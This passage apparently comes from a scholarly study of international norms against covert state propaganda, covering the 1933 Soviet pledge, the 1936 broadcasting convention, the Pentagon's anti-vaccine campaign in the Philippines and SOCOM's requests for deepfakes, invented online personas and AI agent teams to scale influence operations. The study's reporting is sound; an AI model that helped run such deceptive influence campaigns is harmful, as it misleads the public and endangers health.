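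Sceptics such as the historian Bret Devereaux offer a simpler explanation, that modern armies gave up gas because it does little for them. Their troops have masks and suits, they move fast and spread out, and high explosive kills more reliably and doesn't depend on the wind. On this account, the great powers banned a weapon they did not need, and those who still want it are weaker or more static armies, or governments attacking people who have no protection.

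The record of who has used chemical weapons supports the sceptics. Italy in Ethiopia, Iraq at Halabja and Assad in the Damascus suburbs all gassed people who could neither protect themselves nor retaliate in kind. In Ukraine, where the front has hardened into trenches, tear gas has become useful again, and Russia has used it. The sceptics' account also fits the restraint of the Second World War, though fear of retaliation probably mattered more there than the limits of the weapon.

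Price's account better explains what governments said and some of what they declined to do. American planners wanted to gas Japanese garrisons in island tunnels, where gas would have worked and Japan could hardly have retaliated with gas of its own. By most accounts, Roosevelt refused. In Vietnam, the US government did not use lethal gas, and it spent years arguing that tear gas did not count as a chemical weapon. Russia denies using tear gas in Ukraine, although soldiers at the front can see the grenades, and it has not used nerve agents in battle there. Governments would have little reason for this restraint and denial if they saw gas as just another weapon of limited value.

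The two explanations are compatible. Gas's low military value made the ban easy for the great powers to keep, and the stigma discouraged violations in the cases where gas would have helped. Covert propaganda, by contrast, is useful to strong and weak states alike, and no government condemned it in advance the way governments condemned gas in 1899. Governments that tried to stigmatize it now would be doing so after most of their intelligence services had learned to rely on it.

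## Propaganda: the 1933 Soviet pledge and the 1936 broadcasting convention

Governments have already tried to ban hostile speech aimed at foreign publics. In 1933 the Soviet Union promised the United States not to sponsor propaganda aimed at overthrowing the American political order. In 1936 the League of Nations opened a convention against inflammatory and false broadcasts, and 28 governments signed it.

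The legal rule against subversive propaganda, meaning messages that urge foreigners to insurrection or civil strife, is older than radio. *International law and the challenge of disinformation*, a Leiden doctoral thesis (Smulders, 2026), traces it to the French Revolution. In 1792 France's revolutionary assembly offered help to every people that wanted to recover its liberty, and neighbouring monarchies took this as a call to revolt. In 1963 the American scholars John Whitton and Arthur Larson wrote that few rules of international law were "more firmly established". That overstated the rule's strength, since both sides in the Cold War had spent years breaking it. The rule also leaves out most modern operations, such as spreading a false story about a president's yacht, because they don't urge anyone to revolt.

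### The pledge of 1933

The United States did not recognise the Soviet government for 16 years after the 1917 revolution, partly because Moscow encouraged revolution abroad. It did so mainly through the Communist International, or Comintern, a Moscow-based association of the world's communist parties.

Britain had already tried to stop this by treaty. In a trade agreement of March 1921, Soviet Russia promised to end hostile propaganda against the British Empire. Six months later the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, complained about speeches at a Comintern congress. The diplomat Maxim Litvinov replied that having its seat in Moscow did not make the Comintern part of the Russian government. He pointed out that the rival Second International sat in Brussels and had counted a Belgian and a British minister among its leaders. Britain answered that the Comintern's leaders included Lenin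 and Trotsky, and that it drew constant support from the Russian state. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935) quotes these notes directly, though it appeared in a law journal in Nazi Germany, which had its own quarrel with the Comintern.

American officials therefore had 12 years of such exchanges to learn from when Litvinov, by then foreign minister, came to Washington. His letter of 16 November 1933 appears in Roosevelt and Litvinov's *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933). In it, the Soviet government undertook to refrain from "any act overt or covert" that could injure the order or security of the United States, including propaganda for changing its political system by force. It also undertook to restrain every organisation under its "direct or indirect control" and any that it funded. In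 a separate paragraph, it undertook not to allow any group on its territory that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order, whether or not it controlled or funded that group.

President Franklin Roosevelt promised the same in return, but only within his powers under the Constitution and American law. The promises were unequal in practice because the Soviet government could silence anybody on its territory, while Roosevelt could not stop American newspapers from attacking communism.

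### The congress in Moscow

The Comintern held its seventh world congress in Moscow from 25 July to 20 August 1935. In a telegram that July, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, Hull had already listed what Washington would regard as a breach of the pledge: discussing the American Communist Party's activities, adopting resolutions about the United States, and letting American communists take part. The congress did all three. Earl Browder, the American party's leader, told the delegates that communists had played a decisive part in the San Francisco general strike.

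The ambassador, William Bullitt, delivered a protest on 25 August. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (1935), Bullitt reported that the deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Krestinsky, told him, "I can tell you before reading it that it will be rejected." The Soviet reply two days later affirmed the principle of non-interference but denied that the government had ever accepted "obligations of any kind with regard to the Communist International".

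Moscow had to claim that its 1933 promise did not cover the Comintern at all, which went further than Litvinov's answer to Britain in 1921. Arguing that the Comintern was independent would not have been enough, because the 1933 letter barred revolutionary groups from Soviet territory whoever controlled them. Hull replied that the wording plainly covered the Comintern, and that a government with absolute power inside its borders could not claim to be unable to keep the promise.

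The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Alexander Troyanovsky, offered an early example of whataboutism. In a press statement that Hull forwarded to Moscow, he quoted the biblical saying about the mote in a brother's eye and the beam in one's own. He said a few American speeches in Moscow were insignificant beside the constant propaganda against the Soviet Union in the United States. His examples came from private citizens, whom Roosevelt had no power to silence.

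Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan also protested. The Soviet government answered Japan by complaining about Japanese support for anti-communist Russians in Manchuria. It told Britain that it could not admit any responsibility for the Comintern, and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that his government did not accept this, according to Hansard (1936), the official record of debates.

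No government went beyond protest. The summaries in the State Department's *List of Papers* show that Bullitt considered the congress a direct violation but advised against breaking off relations. Roosevelt preferred a press statement to a second note. A month after the American protest, the Comintern's youth wing opened its own congress in Moscow and elected Americans to its presiding body. The following July, the United States renewed its trade agreement with the Soviet Union.

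No one asked a court to decide who was right. *Concerning a Russian Pledge* (1935), a comment in an American law journal, suggests that the United States might have doubted a ruling would restrain the Comintern, and that Moscow would not have wanted judges to examine its relationship with that body. Soviet archives opened after 1991 settled the matter by showing that the Soviet leadership had financed and closely directed the Comintern.

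The dispute was over how the pledge applied, since Moscow never claimed a right to spread revolution in America. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect such disputes to do a norm little harm, but this one left the pledge with almost no content. Morse and Pratt's warning about exceptions so broad that they negate the rule fits this case better. The outcome also supports the third prediction, because no outside body could judge the evidence and the accused government avoided consequences by making a countercharge.

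### Proxies then and now

A government that wants to deny an operation can now hire a marketing firm or rely on a friendly businessman. After American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff had posed as American voters online, President Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that the accused did not represent the Russian state, much as Litvinov had said of the Comintern.

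General international law makes this defence easier. It attributes a private group's acts to a state when the group follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control, which outsiders can seldom prove. Under the 1933 letter, an accuser would need only to trace a payment or show that a revolutionary group was operating on Soviet soil. A modern rule could also make payment sufficient, and the Human Rights Council's call to refrain from "conducting or sponsoring" disinformation campaigns is already a step in that direction.

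However, the Comintern was an easier target than a contractor. It met openly, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed its resolutions, so the two governments disagreed only about whether the Soviet government was responsible for it. When a network of accounts is hidden, the accuser must first find out who is paying for it. A contractor can also work from a third country, where a state's promise about its own territory would not apply.

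### What the broadcasting convention banned

Radio let a government address foreigners without going through their rulers. In 1933 and 1934 German stations urged Austrians to turn against their government, and other states feared the same treatment. The League of Nations responded with a convention on using broadcasting in the cause of peace. Governments signed it in Geneva on 23 September 1936, and it took effect on 2 April 1938.

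Article 1 of the 1936 broadcasting convention (League of Nations, 1937) requires parties to stop any broadcast from their territory that incites people to acts against another party's internal order or security. Article 2 forbids incitement to war against a party. Article 3 covers statements likely to harm "good international understanding" if those responsible know, or ought to know, that they are incorrect. It also requires broadcasters to correct errors they discover later. Smulders dates the first treaty reference to false communications to 1952, but Article 3 is 16 years older. Article 4 adds a duty to verify news about international relations, especially in a crisis.

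Article 6 of the 1936 convention requires governments to carry out these obligations by issuing instructions to their own broadcasting services and writing suitable clauses into the charters and licences of independent and private stations. If diplomacy cannot settle a dispute, Article 7 sends it to arbitration or an international court.

The 1936 convention created no monitoring body and no penalties, and it did not forbid stations to hide their identity. A transmitter in Britain that pretended to be German could comply if it told the truth and incited nobody. Belgium, Spain and the Soviet Union signed with declarations that reserved their right to retaliate against hostile stations, in Belgium's case by jamming them.

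### The missing powers and the war

By February 1940, 21 states had ratified or joined the convention, among them Britain, France, India, Brazil and the Scandinavian countries. The status list in the United Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* shows that Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States never signed. According to Hansard's *broadcasting international convention*, a British minister confirmed in May 1938 that the Soviet Union had signed but not ratified.

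In July 1937 a member of Parliament asked whether the convention would stop its parties from answering propaganda by countries outside it, according to Hansard (1937). Britain ratified the convention five weeks later. It did not stop Britain from answering Italy, whose station at Bari had been attacking British rule in the Middle East in Arabic. In January 1938 the BBC openly began its own Arabic service.

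During the war Britain went much further. From May 1941 a station in England called Gustav Siegfried Eins broadcast as if from inside Germany. Its speaker posed as a disillusioned Prussian officer and mixed accurate detail with obscene inventions about Nazi officials. Sefton Delmer, a former newspaper correspondent, ran the station as part of Britain's political warfare. Britain was still a party to the convention and never gave notice of withdrawal during the war.

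Britain's lawyers would have had a reasonable defence of its broadcasts to Germany under the 1936 convention. Articles 1 and 2 protect only parties, and Germany was not one. The ban on false news is not limited in this way, but Britain owed that duty to the other parties, and by 1941 little good understanding remained between Britain and Germany for false news to harm. The BBC's French service is harder to defend, because France was a party. In 1941 the service encouraged listeners to chalk the letter V on walls in defiance of the German occupiers and the French authorities who worked with them. On a literal reading that was incitement against a party's internal order, although Britain could answer that the French government was no longer free.

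Nobody is known to have invoked the convention against either broadcast. By the end of 1940 Germany had occupied all or part of five parties to the convention on the Continent and the Soviet Union had annexed two more, so a third of the parties no longer fully controlled their own transmitters.

### Moscow joins and the West leaves

The convention survived the League, and the United Nations took over its records. In September 1982 the Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Soviet leadership had approved ratification, according to Hansard (1982). The Soviet Union became a party in 1983, 46 years after signing had closed. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Afghanistan and Mongolia followed over the next two years.

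All six refused to let a court hear a dispute without their consent. The Soviet Union also claimed a right to take "any measures" against breaches of the convention and other actions that harmed its interests. Britain objected that this claim contradicted the treaty's purpose if Moscow meant it to change Soviet legal duties. Moscow could use the claim to justify jamming. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament in November 1982 that Moscow was still jamming the BBC's Russian and Polish services.

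Meanwhile four Western parties left the convention. The Netherlands gave notice in October 1982, France in April 1984, Australia in May 1985 and Britain in July 1985. The United Nations records a reason only for France, which said that its new broadcasting law of July 1982 did not appear compatible with the convention. That law had ended the state's monopoly on broadcasting, so the government no longer had the control over programmes that the convention relied on.

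The others were most likely motivated by the fact that the Soviet bloc could now cite the convention against Western stations broadcasting to Eastern Europe. The timing mostly fits, since the Dutch notice reached the UN about three weeks after the TASS report, though 18 days before the Soviet ratification papers.

The 1936 broadcasting convention is still in force, though diplomats hardly ever mention it. Liberia joined as recently as 2005, and Russia is still a party, alongside Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. In principle, the other parties could accuse Russia of broadcasting false news, but Russia inherited the Soviet Union's refusal to appear before a court without its consent.

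### Whether banning propaganda means banning speech

Democracies have long objected that a ban on propaganda requires a censor. To enforce Article 3 of the 1936 convention, an official must decide whether a broadcast is incorrect, whether the speaker ought to have known that, and whether it might harm relations with another country. In the United States, the First Amendment would forbid most such enforcement. When the country ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it rejected any duty under the covenant's ban on war propaganda that would restrict free speech. Several other Western democracies have made similar reservations. In 2025, the Trump administration made a related objection, charging that work on disinformation was censorship.

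The objection is strongest where a government treats unwelcome facts as hostile. Soviet officials jammed the BBC because it broadcast news that the Soviet press left out. In 1981 the UN General Assembly, over Western opposition, declared that states must abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" against one another. A dictator could easily apply those words to an accurate report on his prisons.

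But a government's duty to refrain from propaganda differs from a duty to prohibit others from spreading it. Free speech protects people from their government, and a government that orders its own officers not to run fake accounts silences nobody. Whitton and Larson described the rule as a duty on the government itself. The 1936 convention imposed both duties, since Article 6 covered state services and private stations. If Article 6 had covered only state services, most of the free-speech objection would have disappeared, and France would have had less reason to leave.

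That narrower duty still leaves hard cases. Public broadcasters such as the BBC take state money but make their own editorial decisions, and some exiled newspapers receive government grants. A ban on everyone who receives public funds, modeled on the 1933 letter, would cover both. A ban limited to hidden sponsorship would not affect the BBC, and a newspaper could comply by disclosing its grant, although disclosure might endanger its reporters in a repressive country. Such a rule would also not cover private citizens who spread a foreign government's message because they agree with it, but a free society should probably accept that.

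### Why the convention became a dead letter

Stated support for the convention was moderate at first and later weakened. It had 20 parties when war broke out in 1939, but the most aggressive broadcasters stayed out, and four of its democracies eventually left. States almost never reacted to breaches, and none is known to have used the dispute procedure. The parties with the means and motive to break the rules complied poorly, while many of the others had little foreign broadcasting to restrain. Implementation is the hardest sign to judge because nobody collected the instructions that governments were supposed to issue. The convention's lack of an institution of its own is another sign of weakness.

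The absence of states such as Germany and Italy damaged the convention more than breaches by its parties did. If Britain had kept every article, German and Italian stations would have gone on broadcasting, and British ministers would still have had to answer them. The parties' breaches came later, and no government is known to have cited them as a reason to leave or to start broadcasting propaganda itself. This gives little support to the first prediction, that a sponsor's hypocrisy erodes a norm, though by 1941 the convention had little authority left to erode.

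The convention's wording was a secondary problem. It required governments to control private stations, which suited states that already ran their own radio but was almost impossible for the United States to accept. Phrases such as "good international understanding" also let every government define the offence as it liked.

The 1933 pledge failed for a different reason. Both relevant governments had accepted it, and its wording already addressed the excuse Moscow would use. The Soviet Union broke it anyway, and the United States decided that trade and diplomatic relations mattered more than enforcing it.

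## The United States: a coalition against disinformation and covert campaigns of its own

In 1935 the United States accused Moscow of breaking a promise about propaganda. By 2024 it was leading a coalition against covert foreign propaganda, although its own armed forces had been running covert campaigns for years. It has since ended the coalition and kept much of the apparatus behind the campaigns. The American case therefore allows a comparison between the damage a sponsor does by secretly violating a norm and the damage it does by openly abandoning it.

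### The 2024 framework

In January 2024 the State Department launched the Framework to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation, which gave allied governments a shared account of the threat. Governments that endorsed it agreed to write national strategies that protect free expression and elections and promote openness about who owns the media. They also agreed to set up dedicated institutions, build the technical capacity to detect foreign campaigns, support independent media and fact-checkers, and cooperate through international organisations.

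Britain and Canada endorsed it alongside the United States in February. The Government of Canada's *Joint statement by Canada, United States and United Kingdom* (2024) contrasts an international order based on law with "an alternate vision defined by autocratic impunity". The coalition eventually included 21 countries, according to Just Security's *Is the U.S. Abandoning the Fight Against Foreign Information Operations?*

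The Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that exposed Russian and Chinese campaigns, was mainly responsible for this work. Its head, James Rubin, stated the principle more broadly than the framework did. He told an interviewer that every government should be free to convey its views, but "they should have to admit who they are".

None of the framework's five areas required governments to give up their own covert campaigns, so the United States could run them without breaching the text. But it had promised restraint in the Human Rights Council's 2022 resolution and the 2023 Global Declaration, and Rubin's principle applied to the United States as much as to Russia.

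### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

The worst known American breach came before all of these promises, but the public learned of it only in June 2024, five months after the framework's launch. This account follows Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers.

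In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. The order let commanders run psychological operations against the two countries without the approval of American embassies, which they had previously needed in peacetime. Congress explicitly authorised clandestine influence operations outside war zones in the same year.

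Early in 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. China was also promising vaccines to poorer countries, while Washington planned to vaccinate Americans first. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors to strike back. An officer involved in the campaign said that "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's" vaccines.

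Soldiers and contractors at the US military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos and told other Filipinos that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines were fake or dangerous. Reuters identified at least 300 of their accounts on X. Nearly all were created in the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version for Muslim audiences. Its accounts spread the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which the manufacturer Sinovac denied.

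At least six senior State Department officials responsible for South-East Asia objected to the campaign. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese," one of them recalled thinking. Under the 2019 order, they could not stop it. Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its accounts were easy to identify. Officers promised to end the Covid-19 propaganda and asked the company to leave the accounts up for counterterrorism work, but the propaganda continued. The executives then complained to President Joe Biden's new National Security Council, which in the spring of 2021 ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messages. Some deceptive posts about the pandemic continued into the summer.

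Sinovac's vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. In June 2021, when only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. Reuters could not establish how many people saw the American posts or whether the posts deterred anyone from getting vaccinated. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. Many Filipinos already distrusted China, and many distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine. The campaign may have changed few minds, but it tried to discourage people from taking a vaccine that the World Health Organization had approved.

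The Philippine health department said the findings deserved investigation, and a Philippine Senate committee held a hearing. In a written reply to the Philippine government, the Pentagon admitted that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and made missteps. The episode did not disrupt the alliance, however. The Philippines wanted American support against China in the South China Sea, and in late July the United States announced $500 million in military aid. China's foreign ministry told Reuters it had long said that the US government manipulated social media.

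A senior Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign. A spokeswoman said that the military used social media to counter malign influence and that China had started a disinformation campaign of its own. Her answer combined whataboutism with a claim of reprisal, much like Italy's defence of its gas attacks in Ethiopia, although Filipinos had done nothing to provoke a reprisal.

### The accounts that Twitter and Meta removed

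Some of the Pentagon's accounts had already come to light in July and August 2022, when Twitter and Meta took down the overlapping networks that Stanford and Graphika then studied. Meta (2022) reported removing 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts that targeted a dozen countries, including Iran, Russia, Afghanistan and Somalia. Its investigators found links to "individuals associated with the US military", although the operators had tried to hide their identities. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* describes a series of campaigns over almost five years on Twitter, Meta's platforms and five others.

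Hardly any real users responded to the posts. Some of the posts repeated wild rumours, such as a claim that Iran had sent home the bodies of Afghan refugees with organs missing.

Meta's announcement also covered a Chinese network of 81 Facebook accounts and a Russian one of 1,633. The company had applied the same rule to the United States, China and Russia, which no international body does. This gave its finding about the American network unusual credibility, and China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, reported it in *Deceptive tactics deployed to promote pro-West, anti-China narratives on social media*. Beijing did not need to invent anything, because American companies and researchers had supplied the evidence.

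Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, ordered a review of the military's online influence work. A senior defence official told Reuters that Facebook's complaints had prompted an earlier inquiry in late 2021, which found messages "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The Pentagon then cancelled parts of Esper's order. Commanders again had to work closely with American diplomats, and the new policy restricted messages aimed at whole populations.

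This was a real change, and the closest the United States has come to turning its promises into orders for its own forces. But the auditors also criticized the quality of the deception, faulting the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024, the month of the joint statement with Britain and Canada, the same company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

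### What special operations forces asked for

The accounts that Reuters, Twitter and Meta exposed depended on people to write posts and manage false identities. Documents from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the military's special forces, show what officers hoped AI could add. These documents list capabilities SOCOM wanted from contractors, so they show intent but do not prove that anybody built or bought the tools.

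The earliest request dates from October 2022, and The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* revealed it the following March. U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) wanted better means of conducting "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", including deepfakes, which are realistic videos forged with AI. It also wanted to take over internet-connected household devices to learn which messages a local population would accept.

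Six months before SOCOM published that list, the United States had helped introduce the resolution asking states to refrain from "disinformation campaigns". The officers who drafted the list may never have seen the resolution, in which case no one had turned a promise made in Geneva into an instruction for the forces it concerned. SOCOM published the list openly and used the same word that American diplomats used to condemn others, which suggests that the drafters saw no stigma in the word.

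*The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* (The Intercept, 2024) describes a 76-page list from Joint Special Operations Command, which handles the most secret missions. The command sought invented people with photographs good enough for identity documents, and "selfie" videos with matching false backgrounds that platforms' algorithms could not detect. The stated purpose was gathering information from public online forums, which is closer to spying than to propaganda, though an operator could use the same invented person to post. Daniel Byman, a Georgetown professor who sat on a State Department advisory board, told the reporter there was "a legitimate concern that the U.S. will be seen as hypocritical".

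The most ambitious request dates from 2025. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Document*, SOCOM wanted teams of AI agents with specialised roles "to increase the scale of influence operations". The software would collect online discussions, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly accounts to cite. If a person or group tried to discredit the messages, the software would examine their profiles and networks and tailor messages to them. Planners would also rehearse campaigns on simulated societies. SOCOM hoped to acquire these capabilities within five to seven years.

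SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard answered that humans would oversee any AI system, that the operations followed American law and policy, and that they did not target the American public. He did not mention any promises the United States had made to other countries.

Supporters of such tools point to what rivals do. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, told The Intercept that Russia and China already ran campaigns of this kind and that countering them probably required AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that a tool bought for defence works equally well for attack. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Army lawyer John Tramazzo defended using deepfakes to deceive an enemy in wartime but thought that using them in peacetime would damage US credibility.

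Marco Rubio, who later became secretary of state, told a Senate hearing in 2018 that deepfakes were "the next wave of attacks against America and Western democracies".

### What AI they are known to have used

The networks that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 used AI, but only for portraits. Graphika found that operators had given some invented people AI-generated faces, which they pasted onto photographs of models' bodies and set against unrelated backgrounds. There is no comparable evidence that AI wrote the posts in the vaccine campaign, which began before capable text generators were widely available.

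Since 2022 the best-documented operations have been news sites. Two of them, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, began publishing in 2023. According to The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026), each site mentions American government funding only on an "About" page, and their Instagram accounts do not mention it at all, although Instagram's rules require a label. Two specialists in synthetic media judged that a newscaster in a January 2026 video, who hardly blinked, was AI-generated. Another video, with nearly 1.7 million views, paired a promise of foreign investment in Gaza with an AI-generated picture of a futuristic city.

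DiResta traced the two sites to a network of at least seven, all of which General Dynamics IT was advertising on Google. Posts from their main X accounts had more than 67 million views, and she found no large set of fake accounts behind them. The views jumped and collapsed in a pattern that suggests paid promotion.

She recovered 553 articles from Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America. About 70% mentioned China, and none appeared to portray its activity in the region favourably. She examined 42 articles closely, with help from two language models, and found that most of what she checked was accurate, with only one major factual error. The articles distorted the picture through their choice of stories and through insinuation. One, for example, linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital. She could not verify 31 of the 55 named writers across the network.

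The clearest report of AI-written text concerns La Tilde, another site for Latin America. An anonymous defence official told The Intercept (2026) that the site belonged to the special operations command for the region. The Context's *The Pentagon's AI Propaganda Machine* (2026), which summarises the investigation, adds that the official said a language model generated much of the writing. This official is the only source for the claim about AI. Southern Command, the military headquarters for Latin America, denied funding or operating the site, according to PureSource News.

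Nobody has publicly documented American use of the autonomous agents or the fake personas with selfie videos that SOCOM requested. The evidence for American use of fake accounts run by people is much stronger, but it mostly ends in 2022. That may be because the review worked, or because the operators learned to hide better, as the auditors had recommended.

Whether the news sites count as covert depends on how much disclosure is required. The military classes such sites as overt because a reader who looks for a sponsor can find one. Roy Revie, a researcher who studied their predecessors in 2015, countered that few readers open an "About" page, so the format works as camouflage. The Human Rights Council's call to refrain from disinformation would hardly apply to a site like Entorno Diario, since its facts were mostly right. The site would fare worse under Rubin's principle, because its notice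 names neither the military nor the contractor.

In August 2026, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had secretly given government roles to several conservative veterans with large followings on X, as Techdirt's *Cool Cool Cool* (2026) recounts. One of them, Kurt Schlichter, has nearly 620,000 followers. Records placed several in the office of the under secretary for personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon covertly fills US gov't roles with conservative military influencers*. These are real people commenting on American politics, and the reports do not involve AI or fake accounts, so the arrangement falls outside any norm on foreign influence operations. But it weakens the Pentagon's usual assurance that Americans are not the audience for its undisclosed messages.

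### How the framework ended

Republicans in Congress refused to renew the GEC's authority, and it closed in December 2024. The new administration dissolved the FBI's foreign influence task force in February 2025, and in April Rubio shut the office that had inherited the GEC's work. He accused the GEC of trying to "censor speech it disagreed with".

In September 2025 the State Department told European governments that it was ending the agreements they had signed under Biden. It said the United States had "ceased all Frameworks to Counter Foreign State Information Manipulation", which it claimed had become tools of political censorship. The Russian state news agency TASS reported the statement in *US closes information manipulation countering programs set up under Biden*. Rubin called the decision a "unilateral act of disarmament", according to The Independent's *US ‘terminates agreements with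 Europe’ to help fight disinformation from hostile states*. Darren Beattie, a senior State Department official, said he and his colleagues were proud to have closed the GEC, which he called ineffective and censorious.

The charge of censorship has some basis. Two conservative news companies and the state of Texas had sued over the State Department's support for tools that rated American media, and the Department of Justice (2026) settled the case in April, promising that the practices would not recur. But the settlement was not a court ruling, and by then the government agreed with the plaintiffs. In 2023 a federal appeals court had found that the State Department's contacts with social media companies went no further than explaining foreign actors' methods. Even if the rating tools were improper, the State Department could have dropped them and kept exposing foreign networks.

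The September statement attacked the methods for policing the norm, but no American official claimed that governments are entitled to run fake accounts abroad. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the United States has stopped helping to enforce the norm but has not openly disputed its validity.

The administration kept some interest in countering foreign propaganda. In a March 2026 cable, Rubio told American diplomats to do so on X and to work with military psychological operations units (Satter 2026, *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'*). It also contained instructions for embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders so that American-funded messages would seem to come from local people, according to a Guardian report quoted by Lawfare. Diplomats had been the main internal opponents of the vaccine campaign, and their department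 was now asking them to work with the units that ran it.

The European Union carried on without the United States. Its diplomatic service still exposes foreign campaigns, and its Digital Services Act lets it fine large platforms that handle disinformation badly. This has brought it into conflict with Washington. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it holds responsible for censoring Americans. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the policy targets researchers and fact-checkers. That December the department barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. Human Rights Watch's *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) describes a planned US government website to help Europeans get around the EU's content rules.

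| Period | What the United States said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Officials and senators warned about foreign deepfakes | Esper's secret order; the campaign against Chinese vaccines |
| 2022 | Helped bring forward the Human Rights Council's call to refrain from disinformation campaigns | Accounts with military links stayed online until the summer; SOCOM asked for deepfake video |
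| 2023 | Signed the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online | Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News began publishing |
| 2024 | Launched the framework in January | Awarded the $493 million contract in February; sought undetectable invented people in October |
| 2025 | Ended the framework as a tool of censorship | Sought AI agents for influence operations |
| 2026 | Told embassies to counter foreign propaganda; did not sponsor the Council's new resolution | Ran more news sites with vague disclosure, one reportedly written largely by AI |

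### The hidden campaign and the open withdrawal

The vaccine campaign did more harm to people, or at least risked more. Its effect on other governments is harder to find. When Washington launched the framework, the 2022 takedowns had been public for well over a year, and about 20 governments joined anyway. None is known to have left after Reuters published its investigation. Like the weapons cases, this counts against the first prediction, that a sponsor loses support when its breach becomes public. But these governments wanted American help against Russia and China, and the framework required nothing of its members' own services, so joining it did not mean they thought Washington's conduct acceptable.

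The withdrawal had quicker effects. In September 2024, American prosecutors had charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT and seized 32 internet domains used in a Russian campaign, while the Treasury imposed sanctions. Few other governments can take such measures, partly because so many technology companies are under American jurisdiction. The GEC had also worked with African governments to expose Russian operations. The open withdrawal damaged the norm more than the hidden campaign did, because it removed the state most able to punish violators. This sequence fits Farrell and Finnemore's argument that a hypocritical sponsor can be better than none.

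The administration, however, complained that the GEC had interfered with speech at home. Its officials did not cite the Pentagon's campaigns as a reason to leave, so hypocrisy did not cause the withdrawal.

The fourth prediction, that unpunished breaches spread, has some support. American officials called for more aggressive propaganda after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and Chinese falsehoods about the virus gave Braga an opportunity to act. But SOCOM had been setting up disguised news sites since 2008, so its rivals' conduct was partly a justification for work already under way.

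### The American record on the four signs

The United States' stated support for the norm was strong from 2022 to 2024, when it was the norm's most active promoter. That support is now weak, since Washington has ended the framework and no longer sponsors the Human Rights Council's resolution.

The United States indicted and sanctioned Russians, but no government penalized the United States for its own covert campaigns. Only Twitter and Meta acted against the US networks, and Meta had known about some of the accounts for two years before removing them.

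The United States complied poorly with norms against influence operations up to 2022 and may have improved since. Researchers used to find fake personas but have more recently found paid advertising, and the content they checked is more accurate. The sponsor is still hard to identify, though, and the use of AI appears to be growing.

Implementation is weak. American law restricts military propaganda aimed at Americans but authorises clandestine campaigns aimed at foreign audiences. The rules that followed the review are the main exception, but the Pentagon has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they survived the change of administration.

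## Russia and China: proposals at the United Nations and AI-run campaigns

In 2025 the United States stopped promoting a norm against covert influence, but Russia and China still promote their own rules. Russia has been proposing them at the United Nations since 1998, and China added a clause on AI in 2023. Investigators have traced several of the best-documented AI-enabled campaigns to operators in the two countries.

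### Russia's proposals since 1998

In September 1998 the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent the UN Secretary-General a draft resolution on information security, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. It invited governments to consider whether new international principles were needed, partly to combat "information terrorism". Russia has proposed a resolution on the subject almost every year since, and the UN talks that produced the 2021 and 2025 reports grew out of these resolutions.

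Western governments usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks and data from intruders. Russia speaks of "information security", which also covers what people read. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security grouping. The agreement's list of threats includes the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and to their "spiritual, moral and cultural spheres", even when the information is true and shared openly.

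Russia, China and two of those states brought the idea to the UN in 2011 as a voluntary code of conduct. Under it, governments would cooperate to curb information that undermined other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". Western governments saw this as a request for help with censorship. The 2015 revision dropped the phrase about culture and included a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states or with the aim of "undermining their political, economic and social stability". This brought it closer to the Western norm because it restrained governments' own conduct.

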